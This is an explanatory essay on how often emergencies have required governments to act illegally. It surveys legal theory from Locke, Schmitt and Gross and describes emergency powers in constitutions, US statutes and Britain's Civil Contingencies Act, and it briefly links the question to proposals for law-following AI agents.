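# How often emergencies have required governments to break the law

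## What is being counted: five ways a government can act in an emergency

Emergency powers are the extra powers a government may use when war, disaster or another sudden danger leaves no time for ordinary procedure. According to Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt's book *State of Emergency*, nine out of ten constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2019. Governments have also met emergencies by breaking the law, and scholars disagree about how often they had to. Some think a real crisis sooner or later forces a government to break the law. Others think existing powers, a quickly passed statute or an inventive use of the rules has nearly always been enough.

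How often emergencies require governments to break the law now also matters for the design of AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes work should refuse to take illegal actions for the people they serve. Such a refusal blocks a justified action only where there is no lawful way to take it. Where there is a lawful way, the agent can use it, and the refusal does little harm. The relevant frequency is therefore how often governments have no lawful way to take a justified action in an emergency. This is much narrower than how often they break the law in a crisis, and most published figures don't measure it.

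An emergency is a serious danger, to people or to the state, that calls for faster or stronger action than government ordinarily takes. In a 2025 report, the International Law Association reviewed three decades of practice and found that governments had declared emergencies over seven kinds of situation: armed conflict, attempted coups, terrorism and internal unrest, organised crime, natural and technological disasters (including pandemics), financial crises, and migration. A state of emergency is the formal legal declaration that brings emergency powers into force. An emergency and a state of emergency can each exist without the other. The emergency constitution is the part of a constitution that sets out who may declare a state of emergency, on what grounds, for how long and with what extra powers. A standing power is any power to act in an emergency that a constitution or statute grants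 before the emergency begins. Some standing powers require a declaration first, but many do not.

An extralegal act is something an official does without legal authority or against a legal prohibition. Officials need legal authority to act, whereas private people may do anything the law does not forbid. Salzberger (2014), in *The Rule of Law Under Extreme Conditions and International Law*, takes the strict view that officials may use only the powers the law explicitly grants them, and that a ruler who claims a residual authority to act in extreme conditions violates the rule of law unless a legal provision confers it. On this view, a mayor who commandeers a boat without legal authority acts illegally even if no statute forbids it.

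Ratification is later approval of an extralegal act by a legislature or other competent body. *Chaos and Rules*, by the legal scholar Gross (2003), gives the example of Captain Little, an American naval officer who seized a ship under presidential instructions that exceeded the statute. The Supreme Court held him liable in 1804, and Congress later reimbursed him for the damages, interest and charges. Gross reads the repayment as relief for Little that did not make the seizure lawful, which seems right. Other ratifications also change the law. The difference hardly matters for counting, since in both cases the official acted without authority and could not be sure that approval would follow.

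### The five classes

Suppose a river is about to flood a town, and the water will reach the hospital wards in twelve hours. The mayor needs soldiers to evacuate the hospital, and she needs the forty private boats in the marina.

In the easiest case, the government uses a standing power, one that existing law already gives it. For example, a civil-protection act lets a mayor requisition boats and pay for them later, and ask the regional commander for troops. She signs two papers and the rescue begins. Histories of emergency tend to leave out such cases because they make dull stories.

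Fast-track legislation is a statute passed in hours or days to meet a crisis. Suppose the act allowed the soldiers to come but did not cover the boats, and nobody could seize private property without a court order. The regional parliament could meet that evening and pass a one-page bill around midnight, and the boats could be moving by one o'clock. This requires a legislature that can meet, a danger that leaves it time to do so, and a gap that a statute can fill. A statute could not authorize the seizure if the constitution itself forbade it.

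Perhaps parliament cannot meet. The town's lawyer tells the mayor that she can use her everyday power to sign contracts, so she rings the boat owners and hires most of the fleet. The army lends an engineering unit under an agreement on help between public agencies, drafted with snowstorms in mind. To use the boats of owners who do not answer the phone, the lawyer relies on a necessity doctrine, a rule of law that makes an otherwise unlawful act lawful or excusable when it averts a greater harm. All of this is lawful improvisation, which means meeting the crisis by a defensible new use of existing law. If no court would entertain the government's reading of the law, the act is illegal even if a legal memo supports it.

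Because this class includes necessity doctrines, the broader a country's doctrine is, the fewer emergency acts can be illegal there, so seizing a boat may be lawful improvisation in one country and an extralegal act in another. Doctrines that only excuse the official are a borderline case, because the act remains wrongful. An act belongs in this class only if the legal system recognises necessity as a rule. Gross insists that necessity alone does not make an illegal act legal.

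In this case the civil-protection act is in force, as in the first version, but the mayor has never read it, or she cannot stand the regional commander. She calls a friend at the barracks, who sends soldiers without orders, and the police cut the chains at the marina. Every patient lives. The rescue is extralegal, but it is a case of avoidable illegality because two signatures would have produced the same soldiers and boats by the same hour. A historian who notes only the rescue and the lawbreaking will wrongly treat it as proof that emergencies require illegality.

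The last version is a case of unavoidable illegality. By law, only the defence minister may deploy soldiers and no one may seize boats without a court order, with no exception for necessity. The river has risen faster than anyone forecast, the hospital will flood in two hours, and the phone lines are down, so the mayor cannot get either authorisation in time. The mayor orders the soldiers out and takes the boats, saving two hundred patients who would have drowned.

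Gross's scheme is similar to this one. His models of "accommodation" include special emergency statutes, which would cover the first two versions of the flood, and generous readings of existing law, which resemble lawful improvisation. His "extra-legal measures" model covers anything an official does outside the law for the public good and then openly admits. Gross wanted to know how a constitutional order should treat those measures, so he did not divide them by whether a lawful option was available, but that division is needed to count how often illegality was necessary.

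### When illegality counts as unavoidable

An extralegal act belongs in the last class if it meets three conditions: it was justified, the law actually forbade it or gave the government no authority for it, and no lawful substitute could have come in time. Informed people can disagree about each condition.

Breaking the law seems easy to justify in the flood because two hundred lives outweigh some scratched hulls, but real cases are harder to judge. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, observes that national law usually treats necessity as a choice of the lesser evil, and that disputes over necessity between states almost always involve trade-offs among interests and values that often share no common scale. Gross separates two questions that people tend to confuse. One is what to do, judged by results, and the other is whether any available option was free of serious moral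 wrong. A public might agree that torturing a suspect saved a shopping mall full of people and still refuse to approve it. Whether the torture was "justified" depends on which question we are asking. Hindsight can also affect the judgment. If the river had stopped a metre short of the hospital, the mayor's decision would look worse, even though it would have been just as sound at the time.

It is also often unclear whether the law forbade the act. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an AI agent work out its legal duties by predicting what a court would decide, but they note that many rules binding the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. Without a ruling, anyone compiling cases must rely on a scholar's reading of the statute to label an act illegal. Governments also seldom admit to breaking the law. Gross remarks that since Lincoln, American presidents seeking emergency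 powers have claimed that the Constitution already granted them, so the official record contains few acts that the presidents themselves called unlawful.

The hardest condition is the counterfactual one, which concerns lawful options that nobody took. International law has a detailed version of it in Article 25 of the rules on state responsibility, drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. A state can plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if the breach was the "only way" to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Under the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if other lawful means were available, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient", including help the state could have got from other states or through international organisations. Some uncertainty about the future is acceptable if the evidence reasonably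 available at the time clearly established the peril. These rules cover what states owe one another, not domestic legality, but the "only way" test works well there too. For example, it would exclude a mayor who seized boats because hiring them was expensive.

A clear test does not guarantee agreement. After Argentina's economic collapse, two American gas investors, CMS and LG&E, brought claims under the same investment treaty, and Argentina pleaded necessity in both. In 2005 the CMS tribunal rejected the plea because Argentina had other options and its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In 2006 the LG&E tribunal found that a state of necessity had existed from December 2001 to April 2003 and excused Argentina for that period. It relied mainly on the treaty's emergency clause but held that the Article 25 conditions supported the result. Both tribunals had expert evidence,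 full argument and years to deliberate, so historians working from a few memoirs and a cabinet minute should expect to disagree at least as much.

Whether a government had a lawful route depends on how far back we look. Suppose the town council had voted down a civil-protection act the year before the flood. Officials had no lawful route on the night itself, but the council had an obvious one during the preceding year, which was to pass the act. Article 25 covers this with a separate bar that denies the plea to a state that contributed substantially to its own predicament. Applying that bar to domestic cases would leave the last class almost empty, because some legislature could nearly always have passed a better law in time. It seems more useful to count from when officials first had reason to act, since a legislature's earlier neglect doesn't help the person who has to decide that night.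 An official who wastes ten hours and then finds that only illegal means remain still counts as having had a lawful route.

Judgments about whether an emergency required breaking the law can err in either direction. People who broke the law have every reason to say they had no choice, and critics working years later can find a legal clause that nobody would have found during the emergency. Lists of extralegal acts also omit people who obeyed the law. A mayor who waits for the minister, as the law requires, and loses the ward will not appear on such a list, though hers may be the clearest case in which someone should have broken the law.

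### Out of how many, and weighted by what

Even a perfect list of unavoidable illegalities would not give a frequency until someone chose what to divide it by. Suppose that in ten years a country has 1,000 serious fires, floods and storms, declares 40 states of emergency, and faces 4 threats to the survival of the state. For simplicity, the 1,000 events include the 40 emergencies, which include the 4 threats. Officials commit 2 unavoidable illegalities, both during those 4 threats.

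| Denominator | Cases | Share with an unavoidable illegality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All serious emergencies | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Declared emergencies | 40 | 5% |
| Threats to the state | 4 | 50% |

One writer can say that emergencies practically never require illegality and another that half of them do, and neither has made a mistake.

Declarations of emergency leave records that can be counted, but those records are incomplete. The International Law Association distinguishes between states of emergency that a government declares at home and notifies to an international body, those that it only declares at home, and those that it never declares. Domestic declarations far outnumber notifications, so a list drawn from treaty notices would be much too short. Some very large emergencies are never declared. Russia fought the second Chechen war from 1999 without declaring a state of emergency, relying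 on ordinary defence and counter-terrorism statutes. A flood that a town handles with its everyday powers leaves no declaration either. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book covers only constitutional provisions, not statutory emergency powers, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves out a large part of what governments can lawfully do. The total also depends on what is treated as a single emergency. By Bjørnskov and Voigt's count, 99 countries were under a constitutional state of emergency at the beginning of May 2020, nearly all because of one virus.

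The results also depend on which emergencies are studied. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) classed 115 of 853 declared emergencies as unlawful. It found that unlawful emergencies were more likely in autocracies than in democracies, and more likely during political turmoil than during natural disasters. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) looked only at the pandemic and found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. Neither result directly measures how often governments needed to break the law, because a government can violate its emergency constitution for no good reason.

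Threats to the state are the most dramatic emergencies to use as the denominator, and the easiest to define in a way that fixes the result. If a "real" crisis means one that existing legal powers cannot meet, then every real crisis requires breaking the law by definition. The category is usable only if researchers choose cases by the size of the danger, before looking at how the government responded.

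The answer also depends on whether we count emergencies equally or weight them by what was at stake. Suppose governments meet 999 emergencies lawfully, saving ten lives each, and one illegal order averts a war that would have killed a million people. Breaking the law was then necessary in 0.1% of cases but accounted for about 99% of the lives saved. The first figure is more useful to someone deciding how to equip a fire service, and the second to someone worried about rare catastrophes.

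Weighing requires an estimate of the harm that did not happen, in addition to an estimate of what lawful routes would have achieved, and the total can depend on a single disputed episode. It also makes overstatement easy, because the proper weight for an illegal act is only the difference between what it achieved and what the best lawful course would have achieved. If the mayor's seizure saved two hundred patients, and hired boats arriving an hour later would have saved a hundred and fifty, then breaking the law saved fifty lives.

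## The theoretical arguments that emergencies must, or need not, break the law

Several theorists have argued roughly that emergencies by their nature force governments to break the law, which, if true, would make counting cases unnecessary. Many of them start from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). In its fourteenth chapter, Locke describes prerogative, the executive's power to do what it judges best for the public where the law gives no instructions, "and sometimes even against it". He thinks governments need this power because the legislature is not always sitting and usually has too many members to act quickly. Lawmakers also cannot foresee every accident, so enforcing laws with complete strictness will sometimes do harm. His example is a fire that will spread unless someone pulls down the house next door, even though its owner is innocent and the law protects his property.

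### Slow legislatures and unforeseen dangers

A legislature's slowness and its lack of foresight have different remedies. If it is too slow, it can decide years ahead who may act before it meets. If nobody foresaw the danger, a quick legislature can pass the needed statute once the danger appears. Both remedies fail only when the danger is unforeseen and develops too fast for the legislature to respond.

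Slow legislatures were a bigger problem in Locke's England than they are in most countries now. Parliament met when the king called it, a power Locke lists among the king's prerogatives. He also treats much of prerogative as a stopgap, which the executive uses "till the legislative can conveniently be assembled". That wait is shorter when a legislature sits more often.

Locke comes close to estimating a frequency when he writes that the law gives no direction in "many cases", while the executive acts against the law only "sometimes". He adds that early governments had few laws and ran almost entirely on prerogative, until people who had suffered under bad princes passed statutes to limit it. Under the strict view that officials need explicit authority, acting without a law and acting against one are both extralegal. Statutes that grant powers reduce the need for the first, but statutes that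 limit powers can increase the need for the second. A modern state should therefore have fewer emergencies that the law doesn't cover than Locke's England did, and perhaps more in which the law forbids the necessary response.

It is debatable whether Locke was defending illegality at all. *Extra-Positive Legal Measures* (McCardle 2022) points out that, for Locke, ordinary laws give way to a "fundamental law of nature and government", which is to preserve everyone as far as possible. On this reading, someone who pulls down a house to stop a fire obeys a higher law. McCardle builds on this to propose that the executive may act against a statute if a court finds the act consistent with fundamental constitutional principles. In a country that adopted this proposal, many acts otherwise counted as extralegal would be legal, much as they are under a broad necessity doctrine.

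More than a century before Locke, Machiavelli started from the same problem of slowness and reached a different conclusion. In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy*, he observes that no council or magistrate in a republic can do everything alone, and that getting everyone's agreement takes too long when danger is sudden. Rome dealt with this by creating a lawful office, the dictator, whom the consuls could name for a short period to meet a particular danger. He could decide without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but he could not take authority away from the Senate or the people, or remake the city's institutions. According to the journal Azure (2007), Romans held the office dozens of times between 501 BC and its abolition after Caesar's murder in 44 BC.

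Machiavelli concedes that a republic without an office like the Roman dictatorship must either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. He dislikes breaking them even when it works, because people who get used to breaking rules for good ends will later break them for bad ones. He therefore thinks the need for illegality depends on what a republic arranged beforehand. His historical evidence is weaker than his reasoning. He says that no properly appointed dictator ever harmed the Roman republic, but he excludes the worst cases by blaming Rome's later tyranny on men who took authority for themselves through long commands. Many states have followed his advice anyway, if Bjørnskov and Voigt are right that nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions.

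The legal scholar Stephen Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, goes further and denies that urgency is a reason to drop rules. He was answering defenders of the Bush administration, who held that the president could fight terrorism only if he was free of legal limits. Holmes replies that trained people rely on rules most when they have no time to think, and that rules, unlike discretion, can be rehearsed. He describes two nurses who hurried in to prepare a transfusion for his daughter while she lay in a coma. One read the blood type aloud from the bag and the other read it from the chart, and then they swapped and repeated the check. They spent precious seconds on this because people make more mistakes under pressure, and giving the wrong blood can kill.

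Holmes argues that people confuse urgency with novelty when they object that hospitals see the same emergencies every week, while a nuclear terrorist would be new. A cardiac arrest is urgent but familiar, so staff can follow a protocol. The threat of nuclear terrorism is new but will last for decades, which leaves time to consult, plan and revise. For slow dangers like this, he recommends rules about how to decide, such as requiring a second opinion before major surgery. A statute can specify the procedure the government must follow before detaining anyone, even if nobody can specify in advance whom it may detain.

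Holmes's argument works well against the claim that urgent situations call for unlimited discretion. It is less useful for showing that governments already have the powers they need, because hospital protocols are written for emergencies, whereas the law that blocks a rescue is often written for ordinary conditions. Holmes accepts that some rules get in the way and should go, and he gives an example in a footnote. Intensive care units in Michigan adopted a five-step checklist, and bloodstream infections fell by two thirds within three months. A research-protection office then banned the checklist because it infringed the right of patients and staff to informed consent. The rule blocked a plainly good practice, although there was ample time to change it. The hospital example also gives a reason to distrust officials who say they had no time to follow the law. If people under stress misjudge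 which shortcuts are safe, they will probably also misjudge which ones they need, and some of the illegality they call unavoidable will have been avoidable.

### Whether a law can authorise what nobody foresaw

Carl Schmitt (1922), in *Political Theology*, takes the foresight problem further and argues that no legal rule can govern a true emergency. Schmitt was a German constitutional lawyer who later joined the Nazi regime and defended Hitler's killing of political opponents without trial. Many scholars who reject his politics still take this argument seriously.

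1. A legal rule describes a kind of situation in advance and attaches consequences to it.
2. Nobody can know in advance the details of an extreme emergency, or what will be necessary to end it.
3. A constitution therefore cannot fix the conditions for emergency action or its limits. The most it can do is name who may act.
4. Whoever decides that an exception exists, and what to do about it, stands outside the ordinary legal order and is the real sovereign.

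He adds that rules only work in roughly normal conditions, since no norm "is applicable to chaos".

The problem is in the third step. If nobody can foresee what an emergency will require, a legislature cannot list every measure it should permit, but it can still grant a power broad enough to cover measures it has not listed. A statute that lets a minister "take any measure necessary to protect life during a flood" covers pumps, boats and methods that nobody had thought of when it was drafted.

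Schmitt's own main example supports this reply. Article 48 of the German constitution of 1919 let the president declare an exception, and the Reichstag, the German parliament, could demand an end to it at any time. Schmitt read the article as placing no limit on what the president could do in the meantime. On that reading, a president who used it against a danger nobody had foreseen in 1919 would have been using an existing legal power. If Schmitt is right about Article 48, his example shows that emergency action is hard to limit by law, but not that it is hard to authorize, and a government is forced to break the law only when the law doesn't permit the action it needs to take.

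The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* gives the related reply that legal systems contain rules about who decides as well as what to decide, so they can provide for cases nobody foresaw. It also observes that in many Western democracies nobody can suspend the whole legal order. It would be odd to conclude that those countries have no legal order, though they may be badly prepared for an extreme emergency.

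Schmitt's exception is also much narrower than an emergency in the everyday sense. He writes that not every police measure or emergency decree is an exception, and that a true exception involves unlimited authority and the suspension of the entire existing order. Floods, epidemics and most terrorist attacks fall well short of this. He dismisses Locke as having no place for the exception, but, as *Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* notes, he never discusses Locke's account of prerogative. Locke's account is more useful for counting cases, because it covers house fires as well as the collapse of the state.

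The political theorist Nomi Lazar, in *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), rejects the idea of a separate exceptional zone. She argues that emergencies are a matter of urgency and scale, which come in degrees, so there is no line at which ordinary rules stop applying. Governments already limit rights every day for the sake of order, for instance when they imprison people. Emergency powers do more of the same for similar reasons, a change she calls "a shift and not a sea change". Her argument is directed at both Schmitt and liberals who think that any exception to a rule corrupts it, because in her view both wrongly treat emergencies as separate from normal government.

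Lazar weakens the case for illegality by pointing out that the longer a threat lasts, the more opportunity a government has to pass properly considered legislation. The slowness of legislating might excuse an illegal act on the first night of an epidemic, but it is a poor excuse for the same act in the third week. Her argument that emergency powers rest on ordinary values is less help with the first night, because a statute can grant slightly less power than those values would support, leaving an official without legal authority when he needs it. Lazar also writes that most liberal democracies have standing emergency powers and that the rest use "impromptu" ones when a crisis comes. Some of those impromptu powers may be lawful and others unlawful, so her remark cannot settle how often the law was enough.

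### What broad powers cost

Oren Gross, whose article on violent crises supplied several of the distinctions used so far, would accept most of this. He agrees that a legal system can stretch to cover almost anything, but thinks the stretching does lasting damage. Gross argues that people accept harsh emergency measures because they expect the measures to end with the danger and to fall only on those who caused it, and he finds both expectations unreliable. In 1974, a United States Senate committee reported that the country had been in an almost continuous state of emergency since 1933, with nearly 470 emergency provisions still in force. McCardle repeats Gross's example of Israel, which has been under a state of emergency since 1948 and has used it to issue regulations against COVID-19.

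A court that approves an emergency measure can make it last even longer. In 1944 the United States Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of people of Japanese ancestry from a military area. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge 2004) describes Justice Robert Jackson's reasoning in dissent. Jackson thought the Court did more harm by bending the Constitution to justify the expulsion than the army did by carrying it out. He wrote that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

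Gross would instead keep the prohibition but let officials break it openly. An official who believes that only an illegal act will protect the public commits it and admits it. The public then responds through the legislature, the courts or an election. It may prosecute her, make her resign and pay damages, or it may ratify the act, for instance by passing a statute that shields her from liability. Because she cannot know how the public will respond, she has a reason to break the law only when the need is great. Gross differs here from Locke, who assumed that the people had already consented to any use of prerogative for their good. Dean Acheson, the former American secretary of state, took a realist view, saying of the Cuban missile crisis that the survival of states "is not a matter of law". Gross and Ní Aoláin (2006), in *Models of extra-legality*, distinguish the proposal from Acheson's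 realism, because Gross holds that the law still applies and that the official must answer for breaking it.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus objects that this creates a legal "black hole", a space in which officials act with no law over them. McCardle traces the objection to the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that law entirely constitutes the state, so an official who acts outside the law has no authority. McCardle also worries about victims. Someone who wins a case against the government is entitled to treat the matter as finished, and inviting the public to approve the wrong afterwards weakens that entitlement. Gross says ratification need not stop torture victims from getting compensation, and he could say the same of other victims. But compensation may do little to vindicate a victim when the state paying it has just approved the torture.

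Dyzenhaus's worry applies to very broad statutes as well. If a law lets a minister do whatever the minister thinks necessary, and no court can review the decision, it constrains the minister about as little as having no law would. Gross and Dyzenhaus would both distrust such a statute, but Gross would place extreme acts outside the legal system, while Dyzenhaus would insist on law that constrains them. Tribe and Gudridge, responding to law professor Bruce Ackerman's proposal for a special legal regime after terrorist attacks, are closer to Dyzenhaus. They note that such a regime gains nothing unless it permits steps that the ordinary constitution forbids. They would rather rely on ordinary constitutional law, which they think has more resources for hard cases than its critics notice.

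This dispute affects what a low count of illegal acts would mean. Suppose one country's law lets governors "take all necessary measures" in a flood, while another's lists thirty permitted measures. In each of ten floods, governors in both countries take the same measure, which is not on the list. The second country records ten extralegal acts and the first records none. The first country's zero is correct if the question is whether governors had to break the law. But it is not evidence of restraint, since it may only reflect a loosely drafted statute.

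In Gross's best-known example, the police hold a woman who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. By stipulation, they are certain that she did it, that only torture will make her talk, and that what she says will be true. Gross admits in a footnote that each of these assumptions is open to challenge. The conflict with the law in this example has little to do with slow legislation or a lack of foresight. Lawyers have argued about the situation for decades, which has left plenty of time to legislate, and some have proposed warrants that would let a judge authorise torture in advance. Torture stays illegal because people considered the case and decided to forbid it anyway. Gross wants that ban to stay absolute, and since international law also prohibits torture without exception, a domestic statute could not fully remove the conflict.

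This is a separate way that illegality can become unavoidable, and neither a broad emergency power nor a fast legislature can prevent it. How often it happens depends on how many prohibitions a society puts beyond its legislature's power to change, and on how often a justified act would violate one. It is probably rare, because societies tend to reserve absolute bans for acts that hardly anyone thinks justified. When somebody does claim a justification, that claim is usually the most disputed part of the case.

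### From possible to frequent

None of these writers estimates how often governments have to break the law, but their arguments imply different patterns. Evidence could confirm or refute some of these.

| Writer | What would make illegality necessary | What to expect if the writer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locke | Silent or rigid laws and an absent legislature | Less need where the legislature can meet quickly |
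| Machiavelli | No lawful emergency office | Little need in states that have one, much in states that lack one |
| Schmitt | A danger so extreme that no rule applies | No rate, since the exception is extreme by definition |
| Gross | Prohibitions that society keeps on principle | Some need even under good emergency laws |
| Dyzenhaus | Law without usable powers under real legal control | Less need where courts and legislatures supply them, but a higher count if hollow powers do not qualify as law |
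| Lazar | Missing powers at the start of a crisis | Need that falls as the crisis goes on |
| Holmes | Badly designed rules | Less need than officials claim, above all in familiar dangers |

Writers who defend illegality mostly show that it can be necessary. Gross writes that there "may be circumstances" in which officials should go outside the legal order, and he says in a footnote that he will not try to define them. This claim is modest and probably correct. One good example is enough to refute the view that governments never need to break the law, but it does little to show whether they need to in one emergency out of three or one out of three thousand. Invented examples provide no evidence of how often the need arises.

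An estimate of frequency has to include quiet years as well as crises, because quiet years make up most of the denominator. Schmitt's approach makes this easy to miss. He writes, "The rule proves nothing; the exception proves everything", which may be reasonable for his purposes, because one crisis in which somebody suspends the constitution may reveal more about who holds ultimate power in a state than fifty quiet years.

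The claim that every government must eventually break the law is also weaker than it sounds, because it can be true even if emergencies very rarely require illegal acts. Suppose each emergency independently has a 0.1% chance of requiring one. Over 1,000 emergencies, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Over 5,000, it is more than 99%. A state that lasts long enough would almost certainly face such a case, but it would still have a lawful option in about 99.9% of its emergencies.

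Those who argue that emergencies need not break the law make a similar mistake. Machiavelli and Holmes show that a state can write good emergency rules in advance, but an official during a flood has only the rules that somebody actually wrote. Showing that the law could have provided for an emergency doesn't show that it did, just as showing that an emergency could require breaking the law doesn't show that this happens often.

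Theoretical arguments can at least set an upper limit on how often emergencies require governments to break the law. Apart from cases involving absolute prohibitions, which a legislature cannot lift, illegality is unavoidable only if three conditions hold in the same emergency: existing powers fall short, the legislature is too slow to add to them, and no lawful improvisation is available. The share of emergencies with unavoidable illegality therefore cannot exceed the share in which the rarest condition holds. If legislatures were too slow in 3% of emergencies, at most 3% would require illegality, however poor the statutes were.

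The three conditions probably aren't independent, so multiplying their frequencies would probably underestimate how often they all hold at once. If each held in one emergency out of ten, multiplying would give one in a thousand. But an invasion or a nuclear attack could meet all three by being new, fast and destructive enough to scatter the legislature, so the true figure might be much closer to one in ten. The conditions are most likely to coincide in the worst emergencies, which are also the ones with the most lives at stake.

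## What the law already permits, and how fast legislatures can add to it

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. France adopted the first modern ones in 1795. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of Bjørnskov and Voigt's book, countries hardly ever give them up. Austria is the only country that has abolished its provisions without replacing them.

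An emergency clause in a constitution doesn't guarantee that officials have the power they need. In 2017, only 37.6% of constitutions with emergency clauses named disasters as a ground for declaring a state of emergency, up from 6.9% in 1950. War was named in 48.6% and economic emergencies in 7.7%. About a quarter mentioned "general danger", which could be read to cover a flood or a banking panic. A government whose constitution mentions only war has to rely on statutes for the power to respond to a flood.

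### The Index of Emergency Powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index to compare how much power constitutions give the executive in an emergency. Three of its six components concern how easily the executive can start a state of emergency, and the other three concern what it gains from one.

| Component | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares | The legislature or another body, such as a court | The government or its head |
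| Who must approve | The legislature or another body, such as a court | Nobody |
| Grounds | Only war and natural disasters | Internal security or general danger |
| Dissolving parliament | Not possible during the emergency | Possible |
| Suspending rights | No rights | All rights |
| Censorship and expropriation | Neither | Taking property without due compensation |

They convert each of the six components to a scale from 0 to 1 and take the average. A score of 1 would mean that the constitution places no effective limits on the executive. Suppose a prime minister can declare an emergency (1) over internal security (1), parliament must approve it (0) and stays in office (0), the government can suspend some rights (two thirds), and it can neither censor nor expropriate (0). The total is 2.67, so the average is about 0.44. Ghana's 1957 constitution scored 0.14 and Hungary's 2011 constitution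 scored 0.71.

The index was designed to compare discretion and is a poor guide to whether a government has enough power. It omits some of the powers rescuers most often need, such as authority to deploy troops or to requisition boats and pay for them later. It also excludes statutes, so a government with a low score may still have the powers it needs. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. Bjørnskov and Voigt suggest that autocrats may overstep their constitutional limits without political consequences, in which case similar constitutions would accompany very different amounts of lawbreaking.

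The component on rights matters most for unavoidable illegality, because an ordinary statute cannot authorise what the constitution forbids. In 2017, 118 of 172 countries (69%) had constitutions that allowed the government to suspend rights in an emergency. In the rest, a government that needed a curfew would have to keep it within the limits on rights that the constitution allows in normal times. Many constitutions allow broad limits, so the share of countries that lack the legal powers they would need is probably below 31%.

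### Statutory powers in the United States

The American Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, so Congress has supplied them by statute. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counts 137 statutory provisions that a president can activate by declaring a national emergency. They range from military deployment to agriculture, and some let the president take over communications facilities or freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval. Goitein works at the Brennan Center, a legal research institute that keeps the most widely used list of these powers. Michigan Public's *What Trump can do with emergency powers* (2025) put the full list at 150, including powers that only Congress can activate. An earlier edition of the list (Brennan Center 2019) had 136 powers, 13 of which required a declaration by Congress. Other emergency statutes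 require no declaration. The Insurrection Act, for example, lets the president use troops to suppress civil unrest.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency in a proclamation, which he sends to Congress and publishes. As the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains, the proclamation has legal effect only if he specifies the statutory powers he intends to use, and it lapses after a year unless he continues it. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations from November 1979 to June 2026, or about two a year.

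Few of those 91 declarations responded to an emergency in the everyday sense. Most rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use to impose sanctions on foreign governments and groups. By Goitein's count, only five declarations before 2019 did not involve that act, and all five followed sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and said, "I didn't need to do this." A count of declarations therefore includes many cases where nobody was under pressure to break the law.

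The same list includes an emergency concerning Iran, first declared in 1995, that technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House renewed it late. A strict count of acts without legal authority might have to include whatever officials did under that declaration during the lapse, even though no crisis had forced them to act without authority.

Floods, storms and fires come under a different statute, the Stafford Act of 1988. A governor or tribal leader asks for federal help, and the president decides whether to declare a disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA* (2025) reports an average of 63 major disaster declarations a year over the ten fiscal years to 2024, up from 39 in the act's first decade. USAFacts' *How many disasters are declared in the US?* (2026) also counts smaller emergencies and fires, and reports an average of 125 declarations a year for 2021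 to 2025. There were another 133 between January and September 2026, half of them fires.

In each of these cases, officials sought help through an existing procedure. Some may also have broken a law, which the declarations wouldn't show because they record only the request for help and the answer. Still, over a hundred events a year is a large total to compare cases of lawbreaking against, and it includes only events serious enough to involve the federal government.

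### Britain's last-resort statute

One broad power can permit more than a hundred narrow ones do. Part 2 of the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life, homelessness, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water or fuel.

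The procedure works as follows.

1. Ministers must be satisfied that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that new rules are necessary to deal with it, and that the need is urgent.
2. The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging this would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.
3. A minister puts the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them.
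4. They expire after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

Such regulations can authorise the seizure or destruction of property with or without compensation, ban travel, deploy the armed forces, and override other statutes. They cannot conscript people, ban strikes, create offences carrying more than three months in prison, or amend the Human Rights Act. Ministers must also be satisfied that the regulations are compatible with the rights protected by that act.

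Officials in a hurry may not know what the law lets them do, a problem that lists of powers usually omit. One provision addresses it by letting ministers make a new rule that duplicates an old one if they cannot find out, without risking serious delay, whether they can rely on the old one. Legal doubt therefore justifies using the power, whereas in many systems it would be a reason to hesitate or to risk breaking the law.

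The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) calls the emergency powers in Part 2 of the Act a last resort for the most serious emergencies. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* says ministers should use them only when Parliament cannot pass a statute. In 2020 the British government chose to rely on other legislation against COVID-19 instead of Part 2, and a UK Parliament committee expressed some displeasure at that choice. Canada's Emergencies Act also has a last-resort test.

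On paper, then, a British government can do most things lawfully within hours if one senior minister is available to sign. The exceptions are measures that the act excludes or that would breach protected rights, and cases like the flood in which the phone lines were down, where the person on the spot has no legal power to act and cannot reach anyone who does.

### Laws that authorise their own relaxation

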